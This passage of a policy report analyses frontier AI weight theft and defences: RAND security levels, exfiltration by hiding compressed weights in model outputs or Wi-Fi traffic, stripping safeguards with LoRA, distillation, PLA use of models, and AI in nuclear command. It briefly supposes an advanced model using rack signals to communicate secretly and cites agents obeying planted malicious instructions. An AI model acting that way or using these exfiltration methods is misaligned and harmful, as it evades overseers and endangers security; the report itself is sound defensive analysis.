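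RAND suggests a much lower limit for SL4 of about 5% of the size of the weights per year, enforced by hardware such as deliberately slow cables. For the same model that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years to leak. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, because models still work fairly well with less precise weights, and part of a model may be useful by itself. A copy compressed to a tenth of the size would take two years to leak, by which time the model would be out of date.

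Such a low limit makes it hard to sell the model to the public. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, an allowance of 20 gigabytes a day would serve about 670,000 users, but RAND's SL4 limit would serve only about 9,000. Under the SL4 limit, a company with 100 million users would need roughly 11,000 separate installations, each with its own limit, and an intruder who controlled many of them could collect a different piece of the model from each. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some called them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

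Brown and colleagues also measured how far a thief could compress a model. Developers normally compress models to make them run faster, so the compressed version has to work as it is, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a shared list, so they had to store little more than each match's position on the list. Then they rebuilt the model and briefly trained it again.

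They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
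| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model still worked well after compression. At 11-fold compression, the larger one lost about half its advantage over random guessing, though the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, and a state could use far more. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not whether it still worked. Tenfold compression is a sensible assumption for a defender, but it is unproven for frontier models, which are much larger than any of these.

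To see what compression would do for a thief, Brown and colleagues imagined an intruder already inside the servers of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The intruder hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, which 200,000 fake users collect. The number of days this takes is

T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data each user receives a day, N is the number of fake users and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. With text alone and a tenth of each answer available, the theft would take about 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32-fold would reduce that to about 188. If the company had a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, the chance of success would rise from about 0.2% to 83%. If each user also received one image a day, the compressed model would be gone in less than four days.

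Those assumptions favour the thief. The largest proxy network that CNAS described ran just over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, a tenth as many as in this scenario, and the small model had already lost eight points at 28-fold compression. The calculation also assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the intruder moves. It still shows that images, voice and video make a leak much easier to hide. Brown and colleagues suggest handling these media on separate machines, so that the servers holding a language model need to send out only text.

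They tried three further defences:

- They trained a model so that its weights were harder to compress. This made compression only 3% to 10% more costly.
- They kept rearranging the weights without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could cheaply undo this for a single layer of the model, though recovering a whole model proved much harder.
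- They hid a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to add to a layer and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most promising of the three. It could prove that a theft had happened and show which data centre the leak came from, but it would not stop the theft.

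### The plan for SL5

RAND's SL5 described measures that might work, some of which did not exist in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn that description into something companies can build. It wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding that they need it. The first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), contains 43 controls in 10 families. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

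The draft is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which is the situation that worries Aschenbrenner most. Such a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in even more isolated parts of that network, called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how much data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks.

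The authors left out most ordinary security measures and concentrated on those that take years to prepare.

A company cannot easily add all the draft's physical security measures to a data centre that is already running. The draft borrows from the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Inside the enclaves, the computer racks need their own shielding to stop eavesdropping on their signals. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might use those signals to communicate secretly.

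Chips that meet SL5 take just as long, because designers have to include the necessary features before manufacturing begins. AI companies must therefore press chipmakers for those features years ahead. An SL5 chip would keep the weights secret even if an attacker controlled the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack.

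The draft also sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with repeated background checks and closer monitoring at the top. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. The forms imitate those for an American security clearance, but a private company can search only the records the law lets it see. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such checks are enough to catch a trained spy, and they suggest the government may have to help.

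The draft has other large gaps. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the data cap, which depends on the size of the model. They also do not know whether even two encryption devices in a row could protect a link between distant sites from a major state. No one has a reliable way to detect training data poisoned by an enemy, which could enter the isolated network with legitimate material. Reaching SL5 by 2028 therefore depends on solving several open problems.

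### Guarding what people know

Algorithmic insights are harder to contain than a file locked in one building, because engineers carry them in their heads when they go home. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends RAND's security scale for model weights to these insights, with five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The levels are designed against the same five classes of attacker and build on the protections for weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

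| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Good ordinary security, which most leading AI companies may already have |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against disloyal insiders, separated networks and checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |

Every level above the first relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what the job requires, so fewer people know a complete method. This is much harder than restricting access to weights, because researchers need to understand each other's ideas to improve on them, while most employees can do their work by sending requests to a model without seeing its weights.

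RAND identified 44 ways to steal insights. Most also apply to weights, but several work only because an insight can be so small. For example, a former employee can take one to a new job without copying anything. Output limits protect weights because weights take up terabytes, but they don't stop the theft of an insight that fits in a sentence.

The experts who advised RAND worried most about spies recruiting or befriending staff. They also rated some methods as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Companies' own AI tools pose a newer risk. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code might accidentally reveal a secret technique to an employee who should not know it, bypassing the company's internal limits on access.

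RAND notes that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies want the weights more. Its insights would then be fairly exposed to the method Linwei Ding used at Google, because measures against insiders come mainly at level 3 for insights (ISL3).

### Making distillation harder

Companies that sell access to a model cannot hide its answers from customers, so they can only try to identify customers who use those answers to train a rival model. RAND recommends that, from SL3 up, companies limit how fast each account can send requests and look for unusual volumes or patterns. Monitors should also combine activity across accounts, because a copier can spread requests over so many accounts that none stands out. The company can then block requests or close accounts.

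Alibaba's campaign shows how difficult this is. It involved roughly 1.6 million exchanges a day. If they were spread across nearly 5,000 accounts, the size of the first pool Anthropic banned, each account averaged about 330 a day, which a single customer's automated coding tool could easily match. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also have hurt many honest customers.

Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. But Chinese developers have already got around such obstacles, and a developer that buys other customers' saved conversations doesn't need an account. Checks are most useful for the strongest models, which a company can offer to a small number of customers it knows well.

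Each company sees only the requests sent to its own models, and Zhipu moved to another American company when Anthropic's safeguards got in its way. If companies shared details of suspicious accounts and payment methods, a copier would have more trouble starting again elsewhere. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance among all their proposals. But competitors may hesitate to tell each other about their customers, and a warning usually comes after the copier has collected a good deal of material.

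These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company can rule it out only by keeping outsiders from using the model.

### The price of security

The strictest measures interfere with research most. Many tools for fixing faults in models or studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, and RAND warns that these tools do not meet its requirements for SL3. Some of this research is meant to make AI safer, so tighter security could slow a company's efforts to find out whether its model is dangerous.

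At SL5, researchers could not try out code interactively inside a weight enclave, which is how programmers normally work. Someone would have to test and sign every program before it could run there. To limit the disruption, Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers and AI models run experiments more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. An enclave confined to one building also conflicts with the growing practice of training a model across several sites. Thiergart's group suggests that sites might exchange updates once a day on hand-carried disks, but calls this idea speculative.

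An isolated network would also prevent a company from selling the model over the internet. To allow such sales, RAND proposes a tamper-proof module that would hold the weights and run the model but be physically unable to release the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and in *AI Security Priorities*, experts still ranked building one among their ten most important tasks in 2026. Until one exists, SL5 suits a model that a company uses only for its own research.

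Strict vetting would slow hiring and shrink the pool of candidates. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equal standard. They note that laws in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and in Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its employees. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about driving away Chinese researchers also applies to vetting. Restrictions on travel and conferences could drive away people who value open discussion, and would cut the company off from ideas that outsiders might offer.

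RAND suspected that AI companies renting data centres through a standard cloud service could not meet SL4, because the weights would need at least a separate room and their own controlled connections. A provider might offer this as a special service, but the AI company would then have less freedom to rent whatever computers are available.

This weakness led to a dispute over whether Anthropic meets its own security commitments. In its voluntary safety policy, the company promised to protect its most capable models against corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that the promise has to cover spies inside the companies that host the models. Habryka reasoned that people who control the machines could probably get at the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Jason Clinton, a senior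 security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applies the same protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. Clinton would not discuss particular partners.

The reply answers the charge that Anthropic holds its partners to a lower standard, but it does not show that the standard would stop a partner's own engineers. Habryka's argument has some force because commercial AI chips lack physical protection. The two sides could also reasonably disagree about whether those engineers count as outside spies or as sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic does not claim it can stop. An outside audit of the partners' data centres would do more to settle the matter than further argument about the wording.

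Some measures cause little disruption, such as keeping fewer copies of a model, requiring two-person approval and handling passwords better. They also protect against criminals and insiders, who are more numerous than elite spies. The decision is harder at SL4, for which RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people with the power to overrule product managers. A company that accepts this may lose customers and researchers to competitors that don't.

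### How to test a security level

A checklist can show that a company has installed the right security measures, but not that they work. The SL5 draft currently lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate would mean much.

RAND's classes of attacker suggest how large a realistic test would have to be.

| Level | Attack that the defences should withstand |
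|---|---|
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, or an insider |
| SL4 | 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and a state's support |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion |

A good private security firm could run the SL3 test. At SL4, RAND wants testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. A government's own offensive hackers would be the most convincing testers, because they have knowledge of undisclosed security flaws and experience with human spies that a private firm lacks.

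RAND recommends that testers start on the server that holds the weights and look for a way out, rather than having to break in first. Software planted inside should also keep trying to contact the internet, so that the company learns at once if the isolation fails. Testers should attack each layer separately, and RAND would count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Otherwise a company could pass because one working layer hid failures in the others.

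In *AI Security Priorities*, experts rated clear specifications for such exercises the second most cost-effective of their proposals. The report discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing.

A company could pass an SL4 test of this kind if its government agreed to help. A full SL5 test is hardly practical, because a state would have to spend up to $1 billion and several years attacking a company in its own country. RAND's definition of SL5 allows for this by requiring only a plausible claim of protection, not proof.

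## Whether an army could use what was taken

An intelligence service could probably use a stolen model for hacking, translation or propaganda within a few months. Building it into a weapon or a command system would take longer, perhaps so long that the model would be out of date. No army is publicly known to have done either with stolen frontier weights. The best available evidence comes from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which have spent several years adapting models that anyone can download.

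### Chips, safeguards and military data

A thief needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that American export controls keep from China, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model of 2,000 gigabytes would need at least 25 of them, or 13 if the thief stored each weight in half as many bits. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA research laboratory that asked suppliers for 16 H100s in May 2025, to use with Chinese models for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen chips could run one compressed copy of a frontier model for a small team.

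Export controls make such chips harder to get but have not stopped the PLA from getting them. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The H100 appears in 58 of them and an older restricted chip, the A100, in 177. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology. Some tenders failed and suppliers ran short, but middlemen adapted with methods such as putting American chips inside Chinese-brand servers or renting out computing by the hour.

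Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, has said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a good reason to doubt that the PLA is building a frontier model of its own, but it offers little reassurance about theft, because running a stolen copy takes dozens of chips. A chip shortage would matter much more to a thief who wanted thousands of copies doing AI research.

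The thief may also have the wrong kind of chips. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, is compatible with chips from China's Huawei, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). But an American company has no reason to prepare its model for Huawei chips, so the thief's engineers would have to do that work themselves.

Removing the safeguards is probably the easiest step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can do this, and can also teach a model military vocabulary, by training a small addition to the original weights while leaving them unchanged. For a layer with 5,120 × 5,120 weights, about 26 million numbers, LoRA might add two matrices of 5,120 × 16 and 16 × 5,120, with about 164,000 numbers in total. Training these costs far less than retraining the whole layer, although the thief still needs enough chips to hold the full model.

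PLA researchers have done this kind of retraining on an American model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports on a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT, which answers military questions and helps to gather and process intelligence. Meta's licence forbids military use, but the company has few ways to enforce it once people have the weights.

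The researchers used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that it had achieved much. Her comparison is a little unfair, because she had in mind the trillions of tokens used to train a model from scratch, and a model already trained in the language needs far fewer examples to learn a new job.

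However, there is little evidence that ChatBIT worked well. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna did not. The tests do not measure how often ChatBIT was wrong about things that nobody had yet looked up, which an intelligence officer would want to know. According to Pomfret and Pang, the researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

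It is also unclear how ChatBIT's makers got the weights. Both accounts link ChatBIT to Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, but they also date the underlying model to early 2023, when the first Llama leaked. If ChatBIT was built on the first Llama, its makers may have used a leaked copy.

Secret data gives an army one advantage over AI companies. In December 2024 a state-owned Chinese defence institute applied for a patent on training a military model with material from spies, intercepted signals, maps and public sources, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. A stolen model would suit this work because the army could run it on isolated machines, but it could do the same with a downloaded model.

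### Connecting it to other systems, testing it and trusting it

A stolen language model would supply very little of what a system for directing forces needs. Such a system has to connect ships, aircraft and radars that often use different hardware and message formats, and keep working as units join and leave the network in the middle of an operation while the enemy tries to jam it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes a PLA request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

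Experiments in China suggest that the language model is often only one component of a larger system. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose overall settings for jamming enemy radar, while a separate AI system made rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%, but only in a simulation.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, according to Taipei Times (2025). That is less than five milliseconds per scenario, too short for a language model to reason through them one at a time. The speed is less impressive than it sounds, because either many copies of the model ran in parallel or ordinary simulation software did most of the assessment.

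Testing is harder still. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, collected doubts that Chinese military experts had published. Some complained that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes found that response times fluctuated, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests had used too few samples.

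The last complaint is serious because rare errors take many trials to rule out. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that it makes none in n trials is 0.999^n, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000, an army would therefore need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake, and it would have to repeat many of them whenever it changed the model.

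An army could run 3,000 trials without a failure and would probably still miss a backdoor that the owner had planted. Thousands of outsiders look for faults in a popular open-weight model and publish what they find, but an army hiding a theft would have to test the stolen model without their help.

PLA leaders have long doubted their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think this makes the leaders especially keen on software that recommends decisions. But many PLA tenders require domestic technology, and military writers praise DeepSeek partly because it is Chinese. Some also fear that enemies could manipulate an open-source system or extract data from it. A stolen American model would arouse at least as much suspicion.

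Despite that suspicion, Recorded Future (2025) judges it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. An American model might even be safer in one respect. According to CNAS, AI agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which an enemy could plant in material that the agent reads.

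### What China's armed forces have ordered

Most evidence about the PLA's use of civilian AI comes from procurement documents. A tender shows that a unit wants a product, and an award shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it, but neither shows that the product worked.

The largest public study of awards is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Probasco and her colleagues also work. The three researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick out 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and checked some of the results by hand. Across these notices, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

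McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or institutes with defence ties. Civilian companies have clearly entered the market, although the researchers cannot tell whether the policy of military-civil fusion is the reason.

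The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Notices rose by about 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The study leaves out classified contracts and counts many products unrelated to language models, such as robots and virtual-reality equipment. Its data also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so the study is evidence that the PLA buys from civilian firms, but not that it uses the latest models.

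Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and found none for a major weapon system. Budgets were often small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers conclude that many requests were probably for prototypes, and stress that the documents do not show whether any proposal led to a working system.

Cheung and Lau cover the period after R1. In the six months to October 2025, they found "dozens" of procurement documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek models, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes these as dozens of contracts, which slightly overstates the finding, since a procurement document may be only a request. Cheung and Lau do report that companies, most of them private, won contracts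 for such tools and that some pilots had begun.

The requests cover a wide range of work. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province ordered a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA is actively adopting commercial language models, but they accept that public documents cannot show how widely.

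There is some evidence of military use, mainly outside combat. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) cites a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's latest models in a range of non-combat roles. The report came about two months after the release of R1. That spring, a senior engineer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters also said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

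Psychological warfare may be one of the first military tasks to benefit from a stolen model. Propaganda needs no link to sensors or weapons, and a bad post has few consequences, so the model could be useful almost at once. CNAS reports that PLA Unit 61716, also called Base 311, has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system. Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* identifies the unit as the main Chinese military unit that aims psychological warfare at Taiwan. CNAS does not explain what the system does or whether it is in service.

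All these orders concern models that the PLA could get openly. It can invite hundreds of companies to bid for work on DeepSeek, but a public tender for software to run a stolen Claude model would reveal the theft. Only a few trusted organisations could therefore work on the stolen model, which would exclude most of the civilian firms that military-civil fusion is meant to bring in.

### Weapons work through ordinary accounts

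People who want a frontier model's help with weapons do not always need its weights. In September 2026, Anthropic described six weapons-related cases in which people had used Claude through accounts, often hiding their location or purpose. None of them stole a model or used Anthropic's most capable ones.

| Where | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
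| China | An anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software |
| Russia | A swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision | Simulations and tests on real circuit boards |
| China | Software for planning jamming and attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
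| Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses while evading European trade controls | Tenders, supplier searches and requests for quotes |
| China | Research on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings meant for senior officials |

In the four cases that involved building something, the people already had relevant expertise and hardware, and Claude did the work of programmers or technical writers. The group in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. The group didn't need to hire software engineers, but it still needed flight tests, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument about the difficulty of making complex weapons work.

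Stolen weights would have helped this group mainly by removing interruptions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, and the company eventually banned its accounts. But by then the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

The Chinese air-defence case most closely resembles how a thief might use a stolen model. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences. While building the software with Claude, the user also connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the account but could not switch off the other model. If that model had been a stolen copy of Claude, the user could have had Claude's abilities on a network that Anthropic could not see or control.

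These are only the cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish. They show that weapons developers want leading models and can often get them for the price of a subscription. Small groups therefore have less reason to attempt a theft. A major military would have more reason to want its own copy, because it would not want to send secret designs to an American company's computers.

### Models taken from captured equipment

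An army can also lose AI when an enemy captures the machine that carries it. A small drone cannot hold a frontier model, so the enemy usually gets a compact program for steering or recognising targets.

Someone who has the device may be able to copy the weights straight from its memory if they are not encrypted. If they are encrypted, *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes three main approaches. An attacker can measure the running chip's power, radio emissions or timing, cause faults that make it reveal information, or use the circuits that manufacturers build in for testing. All three require physical possession and laboratory equipment.

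Barbaza and colleagues also demonstrated a method that does not require possession, but it depends on sabotage before the device reaches its owner. A hidden circuit adds a little of the model to each burst of ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, and a nearby receiver collects the pieces. The number of bursts needed is

N = W × p ÷ (8 × B)

where W is the number of weights, p is the number of bits in each and B is the number of bytes hidden in each burst. Their circuit hid one byte at a time. A model with 5 million 8-bit weights would take 5 million bursts, while a frontier model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 2 trillion, or 400,000 times as many.

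The researchers tested the radio link on four small models, including one that detects objects in images, and found that even the largest could be leaked within two hours over a good connection. The test board was too small to also hold an AI chip, so they supplied the models' weights from outside. The experiment shows that the radio link works, but it does not show a model being stolen from a working drone.

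An enemy that captures a model probably gains more from learning how to fool it than from copying it. Engineers can use the weights to design a white-box attack, such as a pattern on a vehicle's roof that makes a drone overlook the vehicle. An army that expects to lose drones can encrypt their models, and can retrain them often so that a trick that works against one version may fail against the next.

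Anthropic documents a related theft connected with the war in Ukraine. A Russian espionage operation, which Anthropic links to the suspected state group Midnight Blizzard, hacked into drone suppliers while targeting Ukraine and other countries. It stole a complete software development kit, the code and tools engineers use to build on a product, for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days taking the kit apart and recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. The stolen material was military AI technology, but Anthropic reports no Russian weapon that resulted from the theft.

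The evidence on Russia's own use of frontier models is weaker. Anthropic judged that the people behind the drone swarm were freelancers and could not verify their claim of Defence Ministry funding. An actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces from photographs, ship-tracking signals and other public information. None of the six weapons cases involved North Korea, but AI companies would not see a model running on a state's own computers, so the absence of a North Korean case is little evidence of what that country could do with stolen weights.

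### Where a thief would lose the most time

A state with China's resources should be able to get enough chips to run a few copies of a stolen model, and to strip its safeguards, without serious difficulty. Connecting the model to military equipment, testing it and persuading commanders to rely on it are much harder. A poorer state might also struggle to get the chips.

The PLA's record gives a rough idea of how long an army takes to put a new model to use. The PLA was reportedly using R1 in non-combat roles about two months after its release, and its tenders often allow three to six months for what are probably prototypes. The best closed models lead open ones by three months in general and by six or seven months in hacking. If a thief needed two months to put a stolen model to work, the general lead would shrink to about one month and the hacking lead to four or five. If building a prototype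 took three to six months, the general lead would be gone before anyone had tested the prototype for combat.

An unreleased model might be much further ahead, which would give the thief time for slow military work. An army that has already built systems around open models may also get more use from a stolen one. According to Cheung and Lau, PLA experts describe DeepSeek as a reasoning core with specialised modules around it. If the PLA builds working systems this way, it could replace the core with a stolen model and keep most of the connections, although it would still have to repeat the tests.

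Analysts could measure how large this danger is by following individual systems from tender to service, looking for repeat orders, acceptance tests and use in exercises, and timing each step. That is becoming harder, because the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer available online. A captured Chinese system containing a recent language model would be better evidence. If such systems regularly appeared within two or three months of a model's release, the argument that armies adopt AI too slowly to benefit from theft would be much weaker.

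## Whether stolen AI could reach nuclear command, and what it would do there

There is no public evidence that any country runs a frontier model, stolen or not, inside its nuclear command system. A stolen model is more likely to affect nuclear decisions from outside that system, by shaping the intelligence that leaders read or by helping an enemy break into neighbouring networks.

### What nuclear command already uses

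Computers have helped the United States watch for a nuclear attack since the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop at which 30 officials and specialists discussed how far this automation has gone. The United States uses what they called classic AI, which follows rules people have written, for tasks such as combining data from several command centres into early warning of an attack. The military is probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. It was unclear whether the military was considering generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

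In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that military planners have preferred tools that always give the same output for the same input, because engineers can check in advance how such tools will behave. They also describe Pathfinder, a newer tool that gives the North American Aerospace Defense Command combined data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to feed separate systems. Pathfinder is still narrow AI, built for one task.

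In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assesses the possible uses.

| Function | What AI does or could do | Long's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for attacks | Combine infrared and radar data, which is already a highly automated job | Probably modest compared with today's risk of a false alarm |
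| Planning | Sort the satellite images behind much American targeting (already in use), plan bomber routes | Fairly low |
| Advising the president | Look up information, suggest questions, recommend options | Grows with each step from reference book to adviser |
| Maintaining the forces | Predict breakdowns, keep software up to date | Low |
| Directing the forces | Find working routes for orders, reassign weapons during an attack | Low for routing orders, high for reassigning weapons |

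The 2025 workshop, however, put planning and targeting among the riskier uses, partly because a planning tool would need a lot of reliable data about the adversary. Hays also rates automated threat assessment as high risk if leaders cannot see how the model reached its conclusion and have less time to decide.

The United States rules out letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions but that a person would stay in the loop for every critical action. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. But attitudes have changed since 2018, when the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy did not directly mention AI.

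Far less is public about Russia and China. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once switched on, would enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. Long attributes this to a lack of clear succession and of trust between civilians and the military. The 2025 workshop had only the opinions of outside experts on China. They expected China to use technology to centralise command further, and noted that Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in himself, would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgement. China has rejected launch decisions made by AI alone, but that leaves room for AI in warning and planning.

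### A stolen model in a state's own warning system

A state that wanted a stolen frontier model to warn of attacks or advise its leaders would have to connect it to radars and satellites whose data the model's maker never trained it to interpret. The state would also have to run the model on secure computers cut off from other networks, and commanders would have to trust the model. The state would have no reason to use a stolen model in its most sensitive system unless that model did the job better than one it could download or build.

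Testing would probably be the hardest part of using a stolen model in nuclear command. A warning system that assessed 1,000 sensor readings a day and mistook one harmless reading in a million for an attack would raise a false alarm about once every 2.7 years. To be 95% confident that its error rate was no worse than that, engineers would need about three million realistic trials without a mistake. They could not ask the model's maker about known faults or receive its corrections. If they had retrained the model to remove its safeguards, the maker's published test results might no longer apply.

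Old equipment is another obstacle. According to the Federation of American Scientists, much of the American nuclear command system is too outdated to support modern AI in operations. Replacing the equipment will gradually remove this obstacle, but certification will remain one.

A person can still reject a false alarm, as Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov did on 26 September 1983. The Soviet warning system showed several American missiles approaching, but Petrov judged that it had malfunctioned and did not report an attack. However, people often trust a machine over their own judgement, especially under pressure, and a missile fired from another continent may leave only 15 to 30 minutes to respond. A language model could make a false alarm harder to reject by supplying a persuasive explanation for it, which Petrov's warning system did not do.

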